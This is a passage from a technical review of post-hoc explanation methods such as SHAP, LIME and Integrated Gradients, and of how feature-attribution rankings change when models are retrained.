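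They also identify a problem with the signs of attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest positive attributions first, so pixels with large negative attributions stay in the picture, and these may belong to the object the network should recognise. Suppose a patch of a kite raises the network's raw score for "kite" by 0.5 and its score for "parachute" by 2. If the two scores were equal without the patch, adding it lowers the probability of "kite" from 50 to 18 per cent, so the patch gets a negative attribution. But the patch still shows part of a kite, which a retrained network can learn to recognise.

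Their main remedy reverses the procedure by keeping the highest-ranked pixels, removing the rest and measuring how much accuracy remains. They also tried adjusting only the network's final layer, which was about 100 times faster than retraining all of it. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR on three small image collections, but Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first in the new tests.

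Keeping features instead of removing them would not help with model A, because a model retrained on x1 alone has the same error as one retrained on x2 alone. Adjusting only the final layer would help in a network version of A. If the frozen layers pass on only x1, the final layer gets no information from data that retains only x2.

Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients as evidence for their tests, because they expected it to win based on its theory. That theory is weak support, given what Bilodeau and colleagues proved about methods with these axioms. The tests also use the same baseline value for a missing pixel as Integrated Gradients does, which may favour it. Integrated Gradients did not always win, and on ImageNet its advantage nearly vanished when they replaced ResNet50 with a transformer, a different type of network. One suspected cause is cancellation. For example,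 for the function (x1 − x2)², Integrated Gradients gives both features zero between (0, 0) and (1, 1), although changing either one alone would change the output. SHAP with (0, 0) as its background does the same. Cai and colleagues did not test SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM.

### Telling models in a Rashomon set apart

Some evaluators avoid these difficulties by comparing explanations with a fixed correct answer. For images, they often count a heat map as good if it marks the object, regardless of which pixels the network used. Rawal and colleagues object that this rewards the same explanation for every model in a Rashomon set. Evaluators who use this test are measuring faithfulness to the data but calling it faithfulness to the model. For the skin-cancer network that relied on the dark corners of a photograph, a map marking the lesion would score better than one marking the corners.

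They propose that a good evaluation should favour different explanations for models that work differently, and should ignore how models behave on unrealistic inputs. Their test, AXE, never runs the model on artificial inputs. It takes the top-ranked features for an input and finds the cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone. The explanation scores well if the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the input.

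AXE was tested with an attack devised by Slack and colleagues. The attacked models base their predictions on race or gender for real people, but on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates. SHAP or LIME then reports the harmless feature as the most important. Across ten such models, AXE gave explanations that named race or gender scores of 0.96 to 1.00, and those that named harmless features 0.68 to 0.77. Two versions of the deletion test rated a wrong explanation as good as or better than the right one in half of the comparisons.

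This is a useful defence against deliberate deception, but it works less well for collinear features. Models A and B work differently, but their outputs differ greatly only on unrealistic inputs, so Rawal and colleagues' two requirements conflict. Suppose model A returns "yes" whenever 2·x1 is above zero. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.99, x1 predicts A's answer every time and x2 predicts it 95.5 per cent of the time, so AXE would give the wrong explanation of A nearly the same score as the right one. At a correlation of 0.9, x2 would still predict A's answer 86 per cent of the time.

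### Faithful, stable and uninformative

An explanation can also be true of every retrained model and still be useless. "The output depends on at least one of x1 and x2" is correct for A, B and C, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of the three models they have.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this complaint into a definition. Suppose a user knows what class of functions the model belongs to and what it predicts for one input. An explanation of that prediction is informative if the functions in the class that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the prediction alone. Günther and colleagues measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can match random labels on cases drawn from the data. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly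 accurate but uninformative, because it rules out no more functions than the prediction does.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The marginal SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can have outputs at those points that produce any required SHAP values, and still fit any labels on a random sample of other cases. If the user knows the tree's maximum depth, this freedom is limited and SHAP becomes informative. Neither result directly covers a boosted model of several hundred shallow trees.

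One of their examples resembles models A and B. Two features are always equal, and the model may return any value in each cell of a grid, as long as its average is zero. Real cases lie on the diagonal, where x1 = x2, but marginal SHAP also uses cells off the diagonal. Changing the model's values in those cells can produce any SHAP values without changing any real prediction, so the SHAP values give no information about how the model treats real people.

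The definition counts only knowledge about cases like those in the data, so it leaves out what a programmer learns from the values (2, 0) about which input field model A reads. The result also depends heavily on what the user already knows. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose facts along with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity, or vouch for the explanation over a whole region around the input. If a lender discloses that its model is linear and that both features average zero, a user can reconstruct model A completely from the SHAP values (2, 0) at x1 = x2 = 1.

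## Stability: what can vary, and how often rankings change

A lender who reruns an analysis and gets a different ranking needs to know what caused the change. Researchers use the word "stability" for at least five comparisons:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and explainer | Two similar applicants get different top reasons |
| The explainer's random draws | Model and input | A second run of LIME reorders the features |
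| The training seed | Data, settings and input | The same training program, run twice, gives two rankings |
| The training data | Training program and input | Next month's model ranks debt above income |
| The kind of model | Data and input | A logistic regression and a boosted model give different reasons |

The last three rows are relevant to the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues, as long as the replacement model is as good as the original. Rerunning the explainer doesn't change the model, but the resulting variation can look like an effect of retraining if nobody measures it separately.

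### Measures of disagreement

Suppose that a share p of trained models ranks feature j above feature k, and the rest rank k above j. Two models drawn at random disagree if one comes from each group, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The minority share, min(p, 1 − p), is the probability that a single model contradicts the majority. It differs from the probability that two models disagree, except when the models split evenly or all agree. At p = 0.1, for example, two models disagree 18 per cent of the time, but the minority share is 10 per cent.

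Researchers use "flip rate" for both the minority share and the probability that two models disagree, sometimes in the same paper. Caraker and colleagues use it for the minority share in their survey of data sets and for the probability of disagreement in a theorem about boosted trees. Below, "flip rate" means only the probability of disagreement.

Both describe a single pair of features. To compare whole rankings, researchers often use top-k overlap, calculated in the same way as the overlap between the hottest pixels of two heat maps. Two top-three lists with two features in common have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. Another measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

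1 − 6 · Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of features and d is the change in each feature's rank. It equals 1 for identical rankings, averages 0 for unrelated ones and is −1 for reversed ones. With ten features, the measures respond to changes as follows:

| Change in the ranking | Rank correlation | Top-three overlap | New leading feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 swap | 0.99 | 1.0 | yes |
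| Ranks 3 and 4 swap | 0.99 | 0.5 | no |
| Ranks 1 and 4 swap | 0.89 | 0.5 | yes |
| Ranks 6 to 10 reverse | 0.76 | 1.0 | no |

The lowest correlation belongs to the change that a reader of the top three would never notice.

### How much the explainer moves by itself

Rerunning an explainer on an unchanged model helps separate the explainer's noise from the effect of retraining. Patel calls the resulting variation a noise floor. Using census records, Patel trained one random forest to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people several times. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The median top-three overlap was 1 for both.

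Patel then changed the input slightly by replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin, and tried six ways of drawing the bins. KernelSHAP's attribution to age typically moved by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor. LIME's moved by more than its noise floor for only two of the six, so a researcher who hadn't rerun LIME could have mistaken ordinary noise for an effect of binning. Rankings hardly changed with either method. Patel never retrained the forest in the main experiment, so these results don't show how attributions vary with the training seed.

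Hwang and colleagues used a dual-seed protocol to compare explainer noise with the effect of retraining. One seed controls model training and the other controls the explainer's background sample. They varied each seed while holding the other fixed, and compared five runs in each case, for five kinds of model on four data sets.

On the two small data sets, with 392 and 988 cases, a new model seed generally changed the explanations more than a new explainer seed. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 cases each, the explainer seed mattered more. A plausible reason is that a larger training set makes the model vary less between seeds but doesn't improve a background sample of 100 rows.

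The explainer noise could be severe. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, one of the large data sets, with ten features describing borrowers, rerunning KernelSHAP changed the leading feature in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. The feature with the highest average attribution came first in 70.2 per cent of runs, for which the formula above gives nearly the same flip rate, 2 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.42. On the two small data sets, the feature with the highest average attribution came first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

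Patel found much less noise for KernelSHAP than Hwang and colleagues did, probably because of the background sample. Patel appears to have used the same 40 rows in every run, so only the sampling of coalitions varied, while Hwang and colleagues drew new rows each time. Ten features give only 1,024 coalitions, which is exactly Hwang and colleagues' budget, so the choice of rows probably explains most of the variation in their results.

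Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the random rows with a few cluster centres that summarise the data made runs agree much better, but also changed what SHAP was estimating. For a decision tree on the same credit data, they compared each explanation's top three features with those obtained using the full training data. The difference exceeded their reference level for random variation in 89 per cent of cases with cluster centres and 6 per cent with random rows.

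The results also depended on the measure. On Give Me Some Credit, almost no pairs of runs exceeded the reference level when the researchers measured the change in the attributions themselves, but 10 to 65 per cent did when they measured top-three overlap, depending on the model and sampling method. For several kinds of model on these data, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

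The protocol doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training seed, because the model seed also affects which settings the tuning procedure selects.

Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on the breast-cancer data, which have 30 features and so 435 feature pairs. They explained one neural network 20 times with KernelSHAP, using a new background sample each time, and then explained 20 separately trained networks. They counted a pair as unstable if its minority share exceeded 10 per cent.

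| What varied | Unstable pairs | Minority share for perimeter and area |
|---|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 rows | 11% | 0% |
| Background sample of 200 rows | 4% | 0% |
| The trained network | 87% | 40% |

Explainer noise can't account for the differences between these networks. The data set is small (569 cases), so the result fits the pattern Hwang and colleagues found.

### Retraining with only a new seed

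According to *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026), Brunet and colleagues showed in 2022 that models with nearly identical overall performance can have conflicting explanations for the same decision. Later researchers tried to measure how often this happens.

Caraker and colleagues made the broadest count, surveying 77 public data sets. For each one they trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds, building each tree from a random 80 per cent of the rows and columns. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed sample of cases and looked only at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. Such pairs existed in 71 data sets, and in 52 (68 per cent of the 77) at least one pair had a minority share above 10 per cent.

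With 20 models, at least three must differ from the majority to pass that threshold. If three models rank two features one way and 17 rank them the other way, 51 of the 190 pairs of models give opposite rankings, a flip rate of 27 per cent.

The researchers call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often fails to reveal an unstable pair. If the true minority share is 10 per cent, the chance that three or more of the 20 models disagree with the majority is only 32 per cent. (They also give 60 per cent, but by their own calculation that figure applies to a true share of 15 per cent.) They estimate that 75 to 85 per cent of data sets are actually unstable.

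However, the survey can also overstate instability. A pair with a true minority share of 5 per cent still has a 7.5 per cent chance of passing the threshold, and one pair is enough to classify a whole data set as unstable. If 20 such pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 79 per cent. This probably helps explain why 35 per cent of data sets with fewer than 20 features were classified as unstable, compared with 93 per cent of the rest. The unstable pair may also be near the bottom of the ranking, where few readers look. The survey shows that some reordering is common, but not that the top of the ranking usually changes.

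The share of unstable pairs within one data set is more informative. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the breast-cancer data and found that 162 of 435 pairs (37 per cent) were unstable. But each seed also came with a new split into training and test data. When they kept the split fixed and changed only the seed, 102 pairs (23 per cent) were unstable.

They conclude that randomness in training causes about 63 per cent of the instability, and that the changing test set causes the rest. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because the new divisions changed the training cases too. The two counts also seem to use different definitions. The highest value in the controlled run is 0.51, which is the flip rate of 50 models that split evenly, but a minority share can't exceed 0.5. The flip rate passes 10 per cent when three of the 50 models disagree with the rest,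 while the minority share passes it only when six do. If both counts had used the same definition, the drop from 37 per cent would probably have been larger.

These results depend on the random sampling of rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned sampling off, all 50 models produced identical rankings. They describe sampling 80 per cent of the rows as XGBoost's default, but XGBoost uses all rows by default, so retraining with default settings would show none of this instability.

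In one part of a study of gene activity in tumours and normal tissue, Bensmail also changed only the seed. The models used 1,000 genes to tell the two apart, and each model's explanation was its average attribution over 200 patients. Bensmail compared explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of attributions are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if every sign is reversed. Bensmail divided the data in 100 ways and, for each division, trained 100 boosted-tree models that differed only in their seeds. Their average similarity was 0.984 with SHAP and 0.939 with LIME, and no pair fell below 0.893.

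That looks much more stable than the survey's results, even though these trees also used 80 per cent of the rows and columns. The difference comes partly from how stability was measured. The attributions (0.41, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.41) have a cosine similarity above 0.999, although their order is reversed. Bensmail's boosted trees gave nearly the same attributions overall, but some correlated genes could still have swapped places, and one such swap would have made the data set unstable by the survey's rule.

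Neural networks trained on the same gene data behaved differently. In each division, most of the 100 networks had similar SHAP attributions, with an average similarity of 0.857. But in 95 of the 100 divisions, at least two networks had broadly opposite attributions, so many genes counted towards "tumour" in one and against it in the other. In most divisions, a cluster analysis found a minority of two to seven such networks. Their accuracy was 98.6 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent for the majority.

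The reversal may matter less than it seems, because Bensmail applied SHAP to the network's raw score for "tumour", while the predicted probability depends on the difference between that score and the one for "normal". If two networks' scores differ by an amount that varies with the input but is the same for both classes, the networks give identical probabilities but can have different SHAP values for the "tumour" score. LIME, applied to the probability, showed no separate group.

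### Text models

Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,000 film-review sentences with five different seeds. They ranked the words of test sentences by attention, an internal weighting of how much the model draws on each word. They called a pair of neighbouring words, such as "not" and "bad", unstable if its order varied by more than 10 per cent across the models, so one model that differed from the other four was enough. Of these pairs, 14.5 per cent were unstable, and training for three times as long did not change this proportion. The average rank correlation for whole sentences was 0.956.

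They also report a far higher figure, 88 per cent, for ten copies of the model with random noise added to the attention weights. These copies were not retrained and may not be equally good models. Attention is a different quantity from a SHAP or LIME attribution. The researchers present both results as preliminary.

In another experiment, they trained 50 XGBoost models on newsgroup posts, with word frequencies as features. Only two word pairs had a flip rate above 10 per cent, and the average rank correlation was 0.905. But 60 per cent of the individual posts had an unstable top word, and 91 per cent had an unstable top three. The explanation of a single post may therefore change more between models than a global ranking suggests.

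The same can happen with loans. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications in which five kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, had correlations of 0.7. They trained 25 models and found that the top reason for rejection differed between models for 43 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants. Adding more models can raise this proportion but not lower it, because an applicant is counted if even one model gives a different top reason.

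### New data and new settings

A developer who retrains a model usually has new data as well as a new seed. Bensmail studied this by reconstructing a published workflow that predicts from gene activity whether a tumour will resist radiation, using data on 915 tumours and 22,835 genes. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 random resamples of the patients and each time listed the 50 genes with the largest SHAP values.

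Two lists shared about nine genes on average. Random lists would share about 0.1 genes, so the models had found some common signal, but refitting the model would replace about four-fifths of a published list.

Each refit had its own test patients, so the lists might have differed because they described different people. Bensmail checked this using the patients that pairs of test sets had in common:

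| Comparison, 40 patients each | Overlap of top 50 genes | Shared genes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different patients | 0.887 | 47 |
| Different models, same patients | 0.108 | 10 |
| Different models, different patients | 0.099 | 9 |

Changing the model replaced most of the list, while changing the patients hardly affected it. However, the models may not have been equally good. Their AUCs ranged from 0.745 to 0.883, though part of that range comes from the small test sets. The workflow also tunes its settings, which may have differed between refits.

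New data don't always change rankings more than new seeds do. Caraker and colleagues trained one group of 50 XGBoost models with different seeds on the same data, and another group with a fixed seed on different random samples of 80 per cent of the rows. They found 67 unstable pairs in the first group and 45 in the second. But the changes can accumulate over many updates. In a simulation with highly correlated features, they added a little noise to the data before each of 50 rounds of retraining. The rank correlation fell from 1.0 in round 1 to 0.18 in round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by the end.

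Bensmail's main study used regularised logistic regression, where the seed has no effect but the developer has to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients. Bensmail fitted 10,000 models, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 divisions of the tumour data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by 0.21 percentage points on average. The top-50 lists from the two extremes shared about 34 genes.

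This change was systematic. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions when the models were strongly penalised, and in none when they were weakly penalised. A new seed reorders features unpredictably, but a developer could have predicted this shift from the penalty alone. They would still have had no reason based on accuracy to prefer one list.

### A different kind of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of four tree-based models and a logistic regression, all trained on each of 24 data sets. It used only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, which gave 93,510 comparisons of two models on one case. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

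A separate experiment included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Cases with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a network agreed with a tree model.

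In a comparison on census data, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same class for every person, but the most important features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have flagged only the logistic regression.

Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression may come from the explainers. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two can give different attributions even for the same function. The models also had to agree on only the predicted class, so one might give an applicant a 51 per cent chance of default and the other 95 per cent. There is no reason to expect the same explanation for both predictions.

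Thackshanaramana included a control that changed only the random seed. Pairs of XGBoost models trained on the same data had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 data sets, and Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. But the models in the main experiment used default settings, and if the control did too, the seed would have had almost no effect on training. The control probably compared each model with a copy of itself, so it is weak evidence that rankings stay the same after retraining.

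### Where rankings hold

Some data sets show little or no reordering. Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost models with the same settings on 11 data sets and counted unstable pairs. Their general procedure also changed the division of the data with each seed, so the effect of the seed alone is probably smaller than these figures:

| Data set | Features | Unstable pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
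| Iris (two classes) | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| California Housing | 8 | 1 | 4% |
| Adult Income | 14 | 10 | 11% |
| Ames Housing | 76 | 643 | 23% |
| German Credit | 20 | 47 | 25% |
| Communities and Crime | 126 | 2,975 | 38% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 168 | 39% |

In a separate test on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age had about three times the attribution, so it ranked higher after every retraining.

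Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to which pairs will reverse. These pairs from the breast-cancer data make the same point:

| Pair of features | Correlation | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
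| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

How often two features swap ranks depends on the average gap between their attributions, compared with how much that gap varies from model to model. If the gap follows a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, the minority share is Φ(−|Δ|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the minority share is 16 per cent and the flip rate is 27 per cent. When Δ is twice σ, they fall to about 2 and 4 per cent.

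Caraker and colleagues checked this formula on 1,325 correlated feature pairs from six data sets. It worked well when Δ was at least half of σ. For smaller gaps, it predicted an average minority share of 40 per cent, but the actual average was 18. This may be because many of these pairs contain features that most of the models hardly use, so the two features tie instead of reversing order. The good fit for larger gaps is partly guaranteed, because the researchers calculated Δ, σ and the minority share from the same models.

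Rankings can also be less stable when the data are unbalanced or have missing values. In simulations with 20 pairs of correlated features, seven pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, and all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. In a similar simulation, deleting 10 per cent of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. Data on fraud and rare diseases are often unbalanced, so rankings of their risk factors deserve more suspicion than the model's accuracy would suggest.

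## Why retraining reorders features

Retraining with a new seed can reverse the ranking of two features only if models with either order fit the data about equally well and training can produce either one. When two features are collinear and have similar effects, models with either order can fit well, but whether a new seed changes the order depends on how the model is trained.

### A direction in which the error hardly changes

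Take the earlier example, in which the true outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise with a variance of 1, but now with any correlation ρ. The best weights are (1, 1). Changing them to (1.5, 0.5) adds an error of 0.5·(x1 − x2), which raises the mean squared error by

0.25 · 2(1 − ρ) = 0.5(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.95, the error rises by 0.025, from 1.000 to 1.025. Weights of (0.5, 1.5) give exactly the same error. One model gives x1 three times the weight of x2 and the other does the reverse, but they predict equally well, so no amount of data can establish that either is better.

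Raising both weights to (1.5, 1.5) is a change of the same length, but it increases the error by 0.5(1 + ρ) = 0.975, or 39 times as much. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference. If we plot the error as height above the plane of the two weights, the surface is a long, narrow valley. Along the valley floor, one weight rises as the other falls, which changes the ranking but leaves most predictions nearly the same.

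The Fisher information matrix is a general way to describe this valley. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights leave their best values, and each eigenvalue gives the steepness in one direction. For two features and noise of variance σ², Caraker and colleagues derive eigenvalues of (1 + ρ)/σ² for moving the weights together and (1 − ρ)/σ² for moving them apart. At ρ = 0.95 and σ² = 1, these are 1.95 and 0.05.

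A small eigenvalue also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the difference between the weights. With n cases, the variance of an unbiased estimate is at least 2σ²/(n(1 − ρ)). For 1,000 cases and σ² = 1, the minimum standard deviation is 0.04 for independent features, 0.20 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.45 at ρ = 0.99. A larger data set reduces the standard deviation, but if the true weights are equal, the estimated difference is still equally likely to be positive or negative in each new data set.

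Caraker and colleagues extend the argument to any smooth loss. If the best model gives two features equal positive weights, and a larger weight means a larger attribution, then the Rashomon set contains both orders for every margin ε above zero. Their proof doesn't require the features to be correlated, but correlation affects how far the weights can move. In the linear example, with a margin of 0.05, each weight can move by 0.16 if the features are independent and by 0.71 at ρ = 0.95. Without correlation, both orders exist but the attributions are nearly tied. At ρ = 0.99, a model can give either feature zero weight, as models A and B do.

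None of this determines where training stops. Ordinary least squares goes to the lowest point of the valley whatever the seed.

### Gradient boosting and the first split

Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the residuals, the errors left by the previous trees. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about features, called splits. If features x1 and x2 are nearly identical, splitting on either one reduces the error by about the same amount, so the choice between them depends on chance, such as which rows the tree received. Caraker and colleagues argue that whichever feature is chosen for the first split keeps an advantage afterwards.

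They reason that once a tree has used x1, the only new information in x2 is x2 − ρ·x1, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². They then assume that the two features win later splits in the proportion 1 to 1 − ρ². Over T splits, x1 gets T/(2 − ρ²) and x2 gets (1 − ρ²)·T/(2 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, that is 84 and 16 out of 100. If attributions are proportional to splits, the ratio between them is

1/(1 − ρ²),

which is 5.26 at ρ = 0.9 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

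Caraker and colleagues compared this prediction with XGBoost models of 100 trees, trained on simulated data with two groups of five correlated features. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions it asks about any case. These are the ratios of split counts within a group:

| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
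| Depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The prediction is far too high for strongly correlated features. One reason is that a single split captures only part of a feature's signal, because it replaces the feature with two values, one for each side of the threshold. For a normally distributed feature split in the middle, these two values retain 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the variance. Caraker and colleagues therefore change the formula to 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share captured. The best fit for one-split trees is α = 0.60, close to 2/π, which gives a ratio of 1.95 at ρ = 0.9. With this α, the ratio can never exceed 2.5, whereas the idealised formula lets it grow without limit.

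Deeper trees don't follow the corrected formula well either. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, perhaps because each tree has room for several features from the same group. At depth 10 the ratio is already 2.23 at a correlation of 0.3, where the features share only 9 per cent of their variance, so most of that imbalance must have another cause. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a deep tree tends to split again on the feature it used at the top.

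The ratio measures the size of the lead, but not how often retraining gives the lead to a different feature. In another simulation with groups of five features and ρ = 0.9, two XGBoost models gave opposite orders for 48 per cent of pairs within a group, but for fewer than 2 per cent of pairs from different groups. The idealised model predicts only 8 per cent within a group, because it treats all features that did not go first as exactly tied. In real models, small differences order those features too.

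### Does going first cause the lead?

A simpler form of boosting shows a gap in the theory behind the first-mover effect. Suppose that each step regresses the residual on one feature and adds a fraction η of the fit to the model. If the outcome is x1 + x2 plus noise, both features start with a covariance of 1 + ρ with the outcome. If the first step uses x1, the residual's covariance with x1 falls to (1 + ρ)(1 − η), but its covariance with x2 falls only to (1 + ρ)(1 − ηρ), which is higher. The second step therefore uses x2. The steps continue to alternate between the two features, so neither builds up a lead.

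Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, acknowledge this alternation. They offer another example, in which the outcome depends on x1 alone. Splitting on x1 is 1/ρ² times as useful as splitting on x2 (1.23 times at ρ = 0.9) both before and after one step, so the ratio reflects x1's real superiority rather than any advantage from going first. For actual trees, they attribute the lead to thresholds, interactions between the levels of a tree and the random choice of columns, so the case for the mechanism rests on experiments.

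The most direct experiment simulated five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 and measured how much of the group's importance went to the largest. This share rose steadily as trees were added to a single boosted model, but stayed flat in an average over independently trained models with the same total number of trees. The rise is more informative than the flat result because averaging evens out random preferences whatever their cause.

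They then compared whole rankings, using 50 features in ten groups. One method explained a single model of about 15,000 trees. Another, DASH, averaged SHAP values over independently trained models; the pool it chose them from had about as many trees in total. The table gives the average rank correlation between 50 runs, along with the usual practice of explaining the best of 30 tuned models:

| Correlation within groups | Large single model | Best of 30 models | DASH average |
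|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.972 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.927 | 0.952 | 0.977 |

The large model was the least stable at every level of correlation, and its disadvantage grew as correlation increased, as the first-mover account predicts. However, its gap to DASH was 0.018 with uncorrelated features, compared with 0.050 at a correlation of 0.95, so about a third of the largest gap has some other cause. The large model also predicted less accurately, with a typical error of 0.73 at a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the best of 30. Each run used newly simulated data, so these figures don't separate the effects of data and seed.

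A test on measurements of 21,263 superconducting materials avoids most of these problems. The data stayed fixed, and the large model's error was only 1.5 per cent higher than that of the best of 30. Its feature rankings still had an average correlation of 0.721 between runs, compared with 0.840 for the best of 30. This is good evidence that adding trees to a single boosted model doesn't stabilise its feature ranking, although the models' settings also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of building trees in sequence.

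### Lasso, random forests and neural networks

Other types of model divide credit between collinear features differently, and a new seed affects some more than others. The ratios in this table come from Caraker and colleagues, who derived the ones for lasso and random forests but did not measure them.

| Model | Derived ratio of attributions | Effect of a new seed on fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1/(1 − αρ²) | Can reorder features if training samples rows or columns |
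| Lasso | Infinite | None, unless features are exact copies |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | Shrinks as trees are added |
| Neural network | No general formula | Can reorder features through the initial weights |

Lasso regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes some weights to exactly zero. Caraker and colleagues state that it keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any positive correlation. That is too strong. Let c1 and c2 be the covariances of two standardised features with the outcome in the training data, with c1 the larger and both above λ. If the loss is half the mean squared error, lasso drops x2 when

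c2 − λ ≤ ρ · (c1 − λ).

If ρ = 0.99, c1 = 2.00, c2 = 1.99 and λ = 1.5, the left side is 0.490 and the right side is 0.495, so lasso drops x2 and gives x1 a weight of 0.50. With λ = 0.5, it keeps both, with weights of 1.25 and 0.25. A difference of 0.01 between the covariances could easily arise by chance in a few hundred cases. A new sample might reverse it and make lasso drop x1 instead, but retraining on the old sample with a new seed would give the same weights.

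A random forest trains each tree separately, so an early choice has no influence on later trees. If 1,000 trees each split once on either x1 or x2 with equal probability, a typical result is 516 against 484, a ratio of 1.07. With 100,000 trees, the typical ratio is about 1.006. Each new seed could still swap the features' order, but their counts would be nearly equal. In practice, the training data usually favour one feature slightly, and a large enough forest ranks that feature first for every seed.

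Caraker and colleagues found that, on the breast-cancer data with a fixed data split, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.922 for random forests and 0.376 for the best of 30 boosted models. Part of that difference probably comes from the tuning, since a different combination of settings could be selected in each run. On California house prices, forests reached 0.998, but their typical error was 13 per cent higher than the boosted models'.

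A neural network's random starting weights can decide the order of the features. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights downhill in small steps, quickly down the steep sides of the valley and very slowly along its floor. In the linear example with ρ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each step removes 19.9 per cent of the remaining error in the sum of the weights, but only 0.1 per cent of that in their difference.

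Suppose one seed starts the weights at (0.3, −0.2) and another at (−0.2, 0.3). After 100 steps, the first model has weights of about (1.23, 0.77) and the second about (0.77, 1.23). Both have a mean squared error only 0.001 above the minimum, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. After 5,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the initial difference would remain, but developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. If a linear model has more weights than training cases, the error does not change at all along some directions, and gradient descent never removes the initial differences along them. Large networks probably behave similarly.

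Retraining a network may only partly reorder its features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports how much each gene's rank varied between training seeds, as a fraction of the list's length. The typical standard deviation was about 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Unrelated rankings would give 0.278. In a list of 1,000 genes, a deviation of 0.10 is 100 places, which reorders many genes with similar ranks but keeps the broad pattern intact.

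### Models that agree on every answer

Retraining can reorder features even without collinearity. Two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have completely different gradients, even if the features are independent. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* for models that output "yes" when a score is positive and "no" when it is negative.

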